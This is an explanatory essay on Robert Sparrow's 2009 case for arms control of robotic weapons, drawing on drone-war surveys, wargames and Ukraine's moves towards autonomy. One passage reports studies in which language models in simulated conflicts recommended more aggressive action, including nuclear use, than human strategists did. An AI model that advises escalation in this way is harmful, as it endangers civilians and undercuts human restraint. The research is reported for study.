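# Robert Sparrow's "Predators or Plowshares?" (2009) and the case for arms control of robotic weapons

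## The article and the weapons it was written about

*Predators or Plowshares?* (2009) is a five-page article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow on arms control for robotic weapons, meaning armed aircraft, boats, submersibles and land vehicles with no one aboard. It appeared in the spring issue of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. Arms control is an agreement between states to limit how they develop, own, deploy or use a weapon. Sparrow thinks robotic weapons need such limits mainly because they make war more likely, whether a government chooses it or it starts by accident.

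In 2009 Sparrow was a senior lecturer in philosophy and bioethics at Monash University in Australia. In a later interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he recalled that he became interested in the subject while writing a paper on robot pets such as Sony's Aibo, when he read up on robotics and noticed how much of the research the military paid for. By then a fair number of people were writing critically about robotic weapons, but Sparrow complained that most of them only called for more ethical debate, and he wanted to find out whether they had "the courage of their convictions".

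### Robotic weapons in 2009

The Predator of the title was a 27-foot aircraft that could stay in the air for about a day and carry two laser-guided Hellfire missiles. Crews working in shifts in Nevada flew it over Iraq and Afghanistan and watched the ground through its cameras. Demand was rising fast. Moore (2009) reported in a US military news release, *Predator passes 500,000 flight hours*, that the fleet had taken twelve years to log its first 250,000 hours and only twenty months to log the next 250,000. More than thirty Predator patrols were flying over the two countries around the clock.

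Other machines had multiplied too. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer gave these figures in his February 2009 essay *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground and had about 12,000 there by the end of 2008. It owned 5,331 drones, almost twice its number of manned fighter planes, and forty-three countries had military robotics programmes. Many of these machines were unarmed. The Raven, which Singer calls the most popular drone, was a four-pound camera plane that soldiers launched by throwing.

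On drones that carried missiles, a person decided when to fire. The US Air Force expected this to change, but slowly. In May 2009, its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* placed the path to full autonomy between 2025 and 2047. The plan made lethal decisions by machines conditional on political and military leaders first resolving the legal and ethical questions.

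Sparrow calls any armed vehicle without a crew an "unmanned weapon system", which here means the same as "robotic weapon". Within that class, a remotely operated weapon has a distant human operator who decides whether to fire. The Predator is the standard example. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A UN expert group has since worked towards much the same wording. The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

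The dividing line is the decision to attack, so an aircraft does not cross it just by flying itself. In 2009, the Global Hawk, a large American spy plane, already took off, flew its route and landed at the click of a mouse, but it had no weapons and did not select targets.

"Predators or Plowshares?" covers both autonomous weapons and weapons with a human operator. Much of it concerns weapons with an operator, though readers who know the later campaign against "killer robots" may expect it to cover only autonomous ones. Sparrow's worry about war starts with a government's ability to send a Predator into another country without risking a pilot, whether a person or the machine decides to fire, and autonomy adds to that worry.

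### What Sparrow concedes, and Arkin's case for robots

Sparrow concedes to his opponents at the outset that remote operation keeps soldiers out of danger. He also grants that real-time cameras reduce some of the confusion of war, which lets commanders use lethal force with more discrimination, and that some aspects of armed conflict might become "more ethical". In the interview he went further, saying it would be wrong not to use a remotely operated weapon if it can do the same task as a soldier at risk and no other ethical problem arises.

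Sparrow can make this concession and still favor arms control because he separates the ethics of using an existing weapon from the ethics of developing it. A commander in Afghanistan may be right to send a Predator instead of a pilot. But if building armed drones makes wars more frequent, it may still have been better for states never to build them.

The same distinction helps with the strongest case for military robots in the magazine. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army funded, argues in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* that autonomous robots could ultimately obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger, fear or desire for revenge. It may have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before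 shooting. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin cites as a likely factor in the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their offences, and its presence might deter some of them.

Sparrow saw no sign that robots would be able to judge whether an attack is lawful in the foreseeable future. He said in the interview that lawfulness depends on context, and gave the example of an enemy tank, which is normally a fair target but might have surrendered or just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren.

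The 2009 article's argument, however, does not depend on his winning that dispute. Just war theory, the branch of philosophy that asks when and how war can be justified, treats conduct within a war (*jus in bello*) separately from the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*). Arkin's claim is about conduct, whereas Sparrow is concerned with how many wars there are. Even a robot that never broke the laws of war could tempt a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided. Arkin's claim is also limited to autonomous robots, so it does not affect what Sparrow says about remotely operated ones.

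Suppose that ten wars would each kill 1,000 civilians, 10,000 in all, and that robots cut the toll of each war by a fifth, to 800. If the number of wars stays at ten, 2,000 fewer civilians die. If it rises to fifteen, 12,000 die, which is 2,000 more than without robots, despite Arkin's improvement in conduct. The break-even point is twelve and a half wars. Arkin could fairly reply that a large enough improvement in conduct would outweigh a modest rise in the number of wars, and nothing in Sparrow's article rules that out, since neither man offers estimates. But Arkin does not make this reply. He lists the lowered threshold for entering war alongside a dozen or so other objections to robots, and does not discuss it further for lack of space.

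### Why states would arm themselves into a worse position

Sparrow argues that states may have reason to give up robotic weapons even though the weapons are useful to each of them. If every country pursues the advantages without restraint, all of them may end up worse off than if none had begun.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. The two-state illustration below is not Sparrow's. Each state either abstains from robotic weapons or deploys them, and higher numbers mean better outcomes for that state.

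| | State B abstains | State B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State A abstains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A deploys** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If State B abstains, State A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by abstaining. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by abstaining. Deploying is therefore better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B, whose position is identical. Both deploy and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had abstained. Neither state has made a mistake, and neither can do better alone, because a state that gives up its weapons while the other keeps them drops from 2 to 1.

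An arms control agreement tries to change these numbers by penalizing violators, through sanctions or lost trust. If violations are always detected, a penalty of more than one point makes abstaining the better choice for each state. If the chance of detection is only one in four, the penalty must exceed four points to have the same effect on a state that weighs the average outcome. This is why verification, the means by which parties check on one another, matters so much to proposals like Sparrow's.

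The game's weak assumption is that mutual deployment is worth less than mutual abstention. Someone impressed by Arkin might say that a world in which every army uses careful robots is better than today's, and put 3.5 in the bottom right-hand corner. The dilemma then disappears, because both states deploy and both prefer the result to mutual abstention. Saving soldiers' lives is another reason for a higher number there. Sparrow therefore has to show that robotic weapons on all sides bring a harm large enough to outweigh benefits he has himself admitted, and he chooses the risk of war.

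Real states were not in identical positions either. In 2009 the United States was nearly alone in deploying robotic weapons, so Sparrow expected it to have little interest in negotiations until its rivals caught up.

### Killing at a distance

A Predator operator can complete a whole combat tour without leaving Nevada and kill people he has only ever seen on a screen. A familiar objection is that this geographic and psychological distance might erode respect for human life and make the decision to kill easier. Sparrow considers this objection and finds it insufficient before he turns to a less familiar one, the risk of war.

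Sparrow responds to concern about remote-control killing by comparing drones with the weapons they might replace. The crew of a battleship shelling a coast from miles offshore has hardly any contact with the people it kills, and the same is true of a B-52 crew on an area bombing mission. Since we tolerate these ways of fighting, Sparrow argues, the concern cannot by itself justify arms control. Arguing that we ought not to tolerate area bombing either would count against a great many weapons and give no special reason to single out robots.

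Singer thought the drone operator's position was partly new. He cites the army psychologist Dave Grossman, whose book *On Killing* (1995) describes how distance makes killing easier and atrocities more likely, and adds that a bomber crew at least shares a few minutes of danger with the people below, while a drone operator shares none. This point is harder to fit into Sparrow's comparison because it concerns risk more than distance, although someone who launches a cruise missile from far away is not in much danger either.

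Sparrow treated the absence of risk as a separate problem. In the interview, he ranked "riskless warfare", the Yale philosopher Paul Kahn's phrase, as the most important ethical issue that robotic weapons raise. Soldiers may ordinarily kill enemy soldiers because those enemies threaten them, and it is unclear what justifies killing enemies who threaten no one on the other side. But this is a question about who is a legitimate target, and the 2009 article's case for arms control does not depend on it.

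Sparrow became more dismissive over time of concerns about distance itself. In the interview, he pointed out that crossbows already let people kill from afar, and said drone operators might be *more* reluctant to kill than artillery gunners because they usually see what happens to the target. He had heard of very high rates of post-traumatic stress among Predator crews, which would be consistent with this, but he described the reports as anecdotal.

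The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh later developed a version of the same thought. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), an editorial that Sparrow co-wrote, summarises his argument. Coeckelbergh accepts that information technology creates a moral distance between operators and targets, but argues that a drone's cameras also show its operators, in unprecedented detail, the people they are watching and what a missile does to them. The operators see the enemy as a person again, and may find killing harder than others who fight at long range do. The editorial leaves open how the two effects combine. Since the overall effect is uncertain, Sparrow was probably wise not to build on it.

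### The reasons left aside, and the order of the argument

Sparrow names four further grounds for concern and says he has no space to discuss them. Robotic weapons make it easier for governments to keep military action out of public view. They are likely to make asymmetric warfare, fighting between very unequal sides, more common and more extensive. Autonomous weapons raise the question of who is responsible for the deaths they cause. And it is doubtful whether such weapons could reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

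In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had already argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody could be if a machine really chose its own targets. Its programmers and commanding officer could not control what it chose, and the machine could not be punished because it could not suffer. He compared it to a child soldier, who acts with some independence but cannot bear full moral responsibility, and concluded that sending such weapons into war would be unethical.

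That argument applies only to weapons that are autonomous in a demanding sense. A landmine also goes off without anyone deciding at that moment that it should, but in the interview Sparrow was content to blame whoever laid, ordered or designed it. He thought the same model would suit even a very sophisticated robot, as long as it lacked consciousness and volition. The 2009 article's case does not depend on this kind of autonomy. It applies to the Predators already flying at the time, and it would still hold if philosophers found a satisfactory way to assign blame for what autonomous weapons do.

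In the rest of the article, Sparrow first considers how robotic weapons may make it politically easier to go to war, and how accidental war could start between rivals whose armed machines patrol close to each other's territory. He then explains why he expects militaries to hand the decision to fire to the machines, whatever their spokespeople promise. Next, he proposes limits and discusses the difficulties of regulating research and checking software. He closes by asking when the United States might have a reason to negotiate.

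## How robotic weapons could make war more likely

The United States wanted robotic weapons largely to keep its own soldiers away from the fighting. Sparrow calls the wish to save their lives morally admirable, but he suspects that American officials also wanted more freedom to use force abroad. They believed that the public would not tolerate many casualties and that this limited their ability to fight. Robotic weapons loosen that limit by putting fewer soldiers at risk. Sparrow fears that they will promote "the illusion that war can be fought without casualties", and that governments may then be much more willing to fight.

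### The political cost of going to war

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting takes lives and money, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer, and the greater the expected losses, the more such settlements there are. Nuclear weapons may have prevented wars by making the expected losses enormous. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that drones could have the opposite effect, because they reduce the losses a state that has them would expect from going to war.

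In a hypothetical dispute over a territory worth 100 points, State A would win a war 60 per cent of the time. If each side loses 20 points by fighting, A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 points from a war and State B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Both therefore do better under any settlement that gives A between 40 and 80. If robotic weapons then cut A's losses to 5, A can expect 55 points from a war, so it would do better by fighting than by accepting a settlement at 50, which would previously have kept the peace. The two states can still agree on a settlement that gives A between 55 and 80, but this range is narrower, and the least B must concede has risen from 40 to 55.

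Walsh and Schulzke surveyed Americans to find out how much drones make attacks politically easier. Respondents read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and the US government planned to attack them with drones, crewed bombers or paratroopers, depending on the version. They then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults, then on 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

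Drones were modestly more popular than paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds that someone gave the plan the top rating were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers, after controlling for factors such as age and party. If 40 people in 100 gave a drone strike the top rating, about 32 in 100 would give it to paratroopers. Without the controls, the gap was smaller and only marginally significant. In the online sample it was somewhat larger. Neither sample clearly preferred drones to crewed bombers, perhaps because enemies had shot down so few American pilots in recent wars. This is a problem for Sparrow's argument, because if a government gains support mainly by bombing instead of invading, it could already do that with crewed bombers before the Predator existed.

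Respondents expected fewer American casualties from drones, but they did not expect drones to succeed more often or kill fewer civilians. This suggests they liked drones because they spare soldiers, though those given the drone story had been told that no American would be at risk. Other experiments in the book are evidence against the idea that drones make the public careless about war. When a peaceful alternative was available and the attack was risky, people wanted to try the alternative first, whatever the weapon.

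Civilian deaths can also reduce public support for military action, so a government that switches to drones still faces a political risk. In an earlier experiment by Walsh on 1,248 Americans, who were not a representative sample, a drone strike that killed civilians lost more support than a raid with about 25 American casualties.

Even the modest advantage of drones over troops may be partly an artefact of the survey design. Respondents who read that the government has chosen drones may assume, for instance, that the area is too dangerous for soldiers. They would then be judging a different conflict, as well as a different weapon, from respondents who read about troops. To address this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told respondents that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Across three experiments,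 support for the attack did not differ between drones and troops.

This weakens the claim that sparing soldiers itself wins public support. It is less clear that it helps anyone hoping for restraint, because governments do not usually choose weapons based on the weather, and voters guess at their reasons. If news of a drone strike leads people to imagine a conflict they find more acceptable, the government still gains their support.

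### Officers, leaders and the public

The choice of weapon may matter more to the people who plan wars. The political scientist and former US Air Force officer Erik Lin-Greenberg asked 78 American military officers whether they would advise attacking a rival's chemical weapons laboratory. He told all of them that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the American force. In a separate survey of 1,609 members of the public, he varied the chance of success too. He reports the results in his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019).

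| | Ground troops | Crewed bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officers who would launch the attack** | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| **Public approval, success likely** | 53% | 61% | 77% |
| **Public approval, success unlikely** | 16% | 20% | 40% |

Each group had only about 26 officers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is very large. Members of the public also preferred drones, but they were more likely to approve of using troops who would probably succeed than a drone that would probably fail. In a smaller survey, Lin-Greenberg asked 303 members of the public whether they would launch the attack themselves, and the choice of weapon made no clear difference to their answers.

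Surveys like these don't directly show what a president would do. They measure support before anyone has died, and leaders can ignore public opinion if they expect success to vindicate them later. Walsh and Schulzke give the example of George W. Bush, who kept insisting that history would justify the invasion of Iraq when the occupation was at its least popular. They conclude that drones probably add too little support to greatly change how often the United States goes to war.

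But Sparrow's argument depends more on what officials believe about public opinion than on public opinion itself. Walsh and Schulzke cite research by the political scientists Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who found that policymakers widely regard Americans as unable to tolerate casualties, and that this view is exaggerated. If so, drones could free leaders from a constraint that was weaker than they supposed, and a survey of the public would miss the effect. Lin-Greenberg, who has also studied American and Israeli drone operations, told MIT News that drones are widening the range of situations in which leaders will use force.

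The journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss, argue that a lower threshold for war could do some good by making states readier to stop atrocities abroad. States often fail to do this because their own soldiers might die. This is a fair objection to anyone who counts every additional war as a loss, but it assumes that governments would use much of their new freedom to rescue foreigners. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, humanitarian intervention was the least popular of four reasons for using force.

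The war in Ukraine shows that war without casualties can be an illusion. Russia and Ukraine use armed drones on an enormous scale and have still suffered hundreds of thousands of killed and wounded. The Predator's crews in Nevada were safe because their enemies could not reach them, whereas drone operators near the front in Ukraine are within the enemy's reach.

Sparrow claimed only that governments might be tempted to think robotic war would be bloodless, not that it would be. The war in Ukraine should make that harder to believe about a war against an equally matched opponent. It is more plausible that governments would be tempted when their opponents cannot hit back. Ukraine is also a poor example of drones tempting a government into war, since Russia invaded in 2022 with a large conventional army.

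### Loitering and accidental war

Sparrow's other worry is that robotic weapons could start a war that no government chose. Because the operators work in shifts, a drone can stay out far longer than a single crew could, and in 2009 American researchers were already working on refuelling drones in flight. Sparrow expected some states would eventually keep armed aircraft and submersibles permanently just outside a rival's airspace and waters, which he calls "loitering".

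Drones that loiter near their targets reduce the warning time before an attack. A drone that flies at 500 km/h needs two hours to reach a target 1,000 km away, but only six minutes from 50 km away. If radar operators spend four of those minutes identifying it, their government has two minutes to decide whether it is under attack and what to do. The government may therefore prefer to mobilise its forces early, which its rival may see as preparation to attack.

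A fighter jet at the same distance would leave even less time, and submarines have carried missiles close to foreign coasts for decades, but Sparrow argues that robotic weapons could make such a presence permanent. Rival patrols would also meet more often. He imagines rival states flying squadrons of armed drones along each other's borders, shadowed by other drones waiting to destroy them. An accident, or even uncertainty about the other side's intentions, could then start a war.

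The risk of war depends partly on how often close encounters occur. If, hypothetically, each encounter had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war, a thousand encounters a year would carry a risk of about 10 per cent, and ten thousand would carry a risk of about 63 per cent. This assumes that an encounter involving drones is as dangerous as one between crewed aircraft, but Lin-Greenberg has evidence that it may not be.

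### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

In November 2017, Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams and asked them to respond to a crisis between two fictional countries. Dakastan, an American ally, was in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. The players acted as military planners and had to agree on what to recommend.

In one scenario, the players had to choose an unarmed plane to watch a suspected terrorist training camp from Dakastan's side of the border. They could send a Predator or an MC-12, a crewed aircraft with similar cameras. Six of the seven teams sent only the Predator, and the other sent both. Their main reason was that the Predator had no crew aboard who could be killed, or captured and shown on television. This fits Sparrow's view that militaries will use drones more readily, though the players could not choose to send nothing.

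Lin-Greenberg explains in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that the central scenario began after a Katunian missile had shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died, with everything else kept the same. Each team had thirty minutes.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. "The gloves are off," said an army colonel. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended a strike. They joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and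 a show of force near the border.

Seven teams is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance. Still, if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams had been inclined to strike anyway, the chance that all three would be in the group with the dead crew was 1 in 35. He also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar case. They wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot had survived.

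In a less reassuring scenario, an attack aircraft from Katunia was heading for an air base that American forces used. It was not answering its radio and would arrive in half an hour. Three teams faced a crewed Su-25 jet. They looked for innocent explanations, such as a lost or defecting pilot or a broken radio, and planned to intercept the jet and give it chances to leave. The four teams that faced an armed drone were quicker to assume that it was hostile, and their plans often left out steps such as warning shots. A fighter pilot on one of these teams pointed out that a warning shot does little good when nobody is on board to see it.

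Lin-Greenberg found the same pattern when he surveyed officers about a similar intrusion. Just over half of those who faced a drone said they would shoot it down, compared with about a tenth of those who faced a crewed plane. Many thought that destroying a drone would not escalate the crisis because nobody would die.

So drones may bring more clashes but less retaliation after each one. In the invented example above, if there were ten times as many encounters but each was one-tenth as dangerous, the yearly risk of war would stay at about 10 per cent. Lin-Greenberg thinks the reduction in danger matters more, and argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones are much less destabilising than people commonly suppose.

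His evidence for restraint comes mostly from the side that has lost a drone, usually an unarmed one. Sparrow worried about the side that sees armed drones approaching and has minutes to decide whether an attack has begun. The intruder game comes closer to this situation, and its players were more suspicious of the drone. But they had half an hour and only one aircraft to deal with. A government facing a squadron six minutes away would have much less reason to wait.

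### Drone incidents between states

Real incidents mostly fit Lin-Greenberg's account. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent an air-defence warship to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. In 2017, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone inside its airspace, though it had not shot down crewed Iranian aircraft that strayed across the border, and Iran made no public comment.

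In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump emphasised that nobody had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes, which Trump said he had called off only minutes before they were due.

In September 2025, around twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down, and NATO did not retaliate against Russia. Both sides would have found it much harder to respond so calmly if the drones had been crewed aircraft, although Russia probably would not have sent twenty crewed aircraft into Poland.

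These cases cannot show that the absence of a crew explains the difference. Governments may send drones on different missions from crewed planes, and they can more easily deny having lost one. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, especially if it has only a few.

### When machines decide to fire

In all these cases, people decided how to respond. Sparrow thinks the danger of accidental war will grow once autonomous weapons decide whether to fire, because one or more of them could then start the fighting.

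The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games does not settle whether robotic weapons would make war more likely. One of the teams that had lost a Predator at first agreed to destroy the missile site, then decided against it for fear of escalation. An autonomous weapon with instructions to return fire would have fired without that deliberation. An incident could also involve deaths. If an autonomous drone mistook a rival's patrol boat for an attacker and killed ten sailors, the rival would be in a position like that of the teams whose MC-12 crew had died. The drone's owner might truthfully blame a malfunction, but this would help only if the rival believed it.

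*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous weapons could fight so fast that a state afraid of losing quickly would turn to nuclear weapons sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger of such speed to a flash crash, in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also describes how autonomous systems might give countries more time, and how automation could make military communications more resilient.

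Researchers have also begun to replace the human players in wargames with language models, as in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, studies of simulated conflicts found that AI systems consistently recommended more aggressive action than human strategists, including the use of nuclear weapons. These findings partly support Sparrow's fear but do not test it directly. The models of 2024 are long out of date, and a language model that advises a government has a very different job from software that decides whether a boat is a target.

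## Why weapons would become autonomous, and why limits are hard to verify

In 2009, military spokespeople insisted that they would never allow autonomous robots to kill people. Sparrow doubted that they would keep this promise, because he thought armies that broke it would gain an advantage in war.

Remotely operated drones need satellite links and other communications, which are obvious targets. A drone that can keep fighting after the enemy cuts its link therefore has an advantage. Computers can also assess some situations faster and more accurately than people. Sparrow expected unmanned weapons to eventually beat manned ones in most encounters. States at war would then have to field autonomous weapons or accept "a severe military disadvantage", much as each state in the two-state game has to deploy if its rival does.

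*Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) quotes Robert Work, then US Deputy Defense Secretary, as saying in March 2016 that the United States would not let a machine make lethal decisions. Work made an exception for things that "go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon would then have to decide how best to compete. The exception and the concern about competitors show how the promise might give way.

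### Speed

Machines already fire some defensive weapons because people react too slowly. Sauer cites Phalanx, a gun that protects US Navy ships, and Israel's Iron Dome, both of which can fire at incoming missiles or shells without waiting for a person. In The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (2016), the ethicist Wendell Wallach put human response time at roughly 250 milliseconds, and often much longer. A missile flying at 600 metres per second travels 150 metres in 250 milliseconds. If a ship's radar first detects it six kilometres away, the crew has ten seconds to recognise it, decide and fire.

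Outside missile defence, Sparrow moves too quickly from unmanned weapons to autonomous ones. An unmanned weapon can defeat a manned one while a person flies it from a bunker. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Yet in June 2026, Ukrainian pilots were still flying their drones to the target by hand (Valle 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*). States would face the pressure Sparrow describes only if autonomous drones reliably beat remotely piloted ones.

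Speed also gives commanders a reason to keep people involved. Sauer points out that autonomous weapons could kill soldiers on their own side much faster than anyone could intervene. Valle thinks full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been a much harder test of communications. Both sides rely on first-person-view drones, small aircraft whose pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut off the video and the pilot's commands. Ukrainian engineers have responded by adding a small computer that can finish an attack without the pilot. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the screen. Software then locks on to the target's image and steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the link fails. More than thirty Ukrainian military formations use one such module,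 the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. That reduces the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half.

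These figures do not come from a controlled trial, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Still, an improvement of this size would give any army a strong reason to buy the software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, though this was about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year.

Armies can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. This is the best evidence that the communications problem Sparrow described does not always lead to autonomy. But a cable limits how far a drone can fly, and War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication,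 said that countermeasures were already in development.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers gives it another reason to automate, which Sparrow does not discuss. Bondar found that people could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day. Ukrainian forces have also used software that lets several drones divide up the tasks in an attack. A person selects the area and authorises the strike once the drones have identified a target. According to The Decoder, the software cut the crew for a strike from nine people to three, and Ukrainian sources reported more than a hundred missions, typically with three to eight drones.

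### Finishing an attack and choosing a target

When a pilot selects a tank and the drone then follows it, only the end of the attack is automated. At 100 km/h, the drone would cover the last kilometre in 36 seconds. It can hit the wrong target, but it cannot start a fight that nobody intended, because a person chose the tank.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and later updated. The paper explains that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Whoever switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The hit rates in Bondar's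 report are therefore weak evidence of how well such weapons work.

There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a gaming entrepreneur now at a drone start-up, described a Ukrainian test in which ten drones flew to the front, lost all contact with their operators as planned, and searched for targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. Pilots later inspected the area with other drones and concluded that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Bondar was wrong to write in March 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield, but this was a single test.

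Russia may have gone further. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, CSIS said that Russian V2U drones carried computers capable of running AI and lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also reportedly selected targets on their own. In July 2026, a Russian drone reportedly chose and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. The source is the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence about how the drone found its target.

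These cases are still unusual. According to the ICRC paper, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians. A person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can step in. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons, are an exception. The ICRC warns that militaries are loosening these limits, for example by developing weapons that circle an area until they find a target.

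In November 2026, the Associated Press similarly cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, but that militaries had not deployed them widely (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Activists who want a ban have little reason to understate how widely these drones are used, so their account is a useful check on the more dramatic headlines.

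The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which would be called the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November 2026 calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its name misleadingly suggests a decisive step towards autonomy. The mission statement that Vincent quotes refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and does not mention machines choosing targets.

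Armies have moved towards autonomy, as Sparrow predicted, but more slowly and unevenly than his argument suggests. They may also never openly break their promise. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expect autonomy to arrive "one small automated step at a time". An army that has already automated navigation, recognition and the final approach needs only a small change to automate the choice of target.

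### Identical drones with different software

That small change would also make a ban on autonomous weapons hard to enforce. Sparrow says an agreement would have to regulate research to stop states from developing them, but much of that research has both civilian and military uses. University engineers who teach robots to play football, recognise patterns or find survivors in rubble are solving problems that weapons designers also face. An agreement would have to define forbidden work without covering so much ordinary research that universities could not comply.

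Sparrow tentatively suggests forbidding the integration of artificial intelligence with weapons. This would allow civilian research such as robot football, but it would apply to a weapon only at the last stage of its development. Ukrainian companies have retrained publicly available vision software on images from the front, so most of the research was finished before they began adapting it for weapons. Liran Antebi, an Israeli security researcher, concludes in *Controlling Robots* that military restrictions will not work unless states also restrict autonomy in civilian technology. Few universities would welcome such restrictions. Antebi adds that software may be easier to transfer or steal than chemicals or nuclear technology.

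Even with a clear definition, inspectors would have trouble verifying limits, because two robotic weapons with the same engines, sensors and arms can have very different abilities if their software differs. Engineers can develop new software in simulation, without touching the weapon, and then install it as an update. Sparrow considers this problem arguably unique to robotic weapons.

A drone might have a camera, a computer, a radio link and a two-kilogram warhead, and require its operator to select each target on a screen. Its owner could later remove that requirement with a software update.

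| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera, computer, radio and warhead** | The same | The same |
| **Link fails after the operator selects a tank** | The drone finishes the attack | The drone finishes the attack |
| **Link fails before the operator selects anything** | The drone lands | The drone searches ten square kilometres and attacks the first thing it classifies as a tank |

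A software update can turn a remotely operated weapon into one that can also act autonomously, but an inspector who weighed, photographed and dismantled it would find no difference. If each update takes ten minutes, twenty technicians could convert 1,000 drones in just over eight hours and restore the old software just as quickly before an inspection.

Inspectors could try to read the code, but few armies would let them. Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones so that Russia cannot copy it. Even if inspectors did read the code, an army could install different software the next day.

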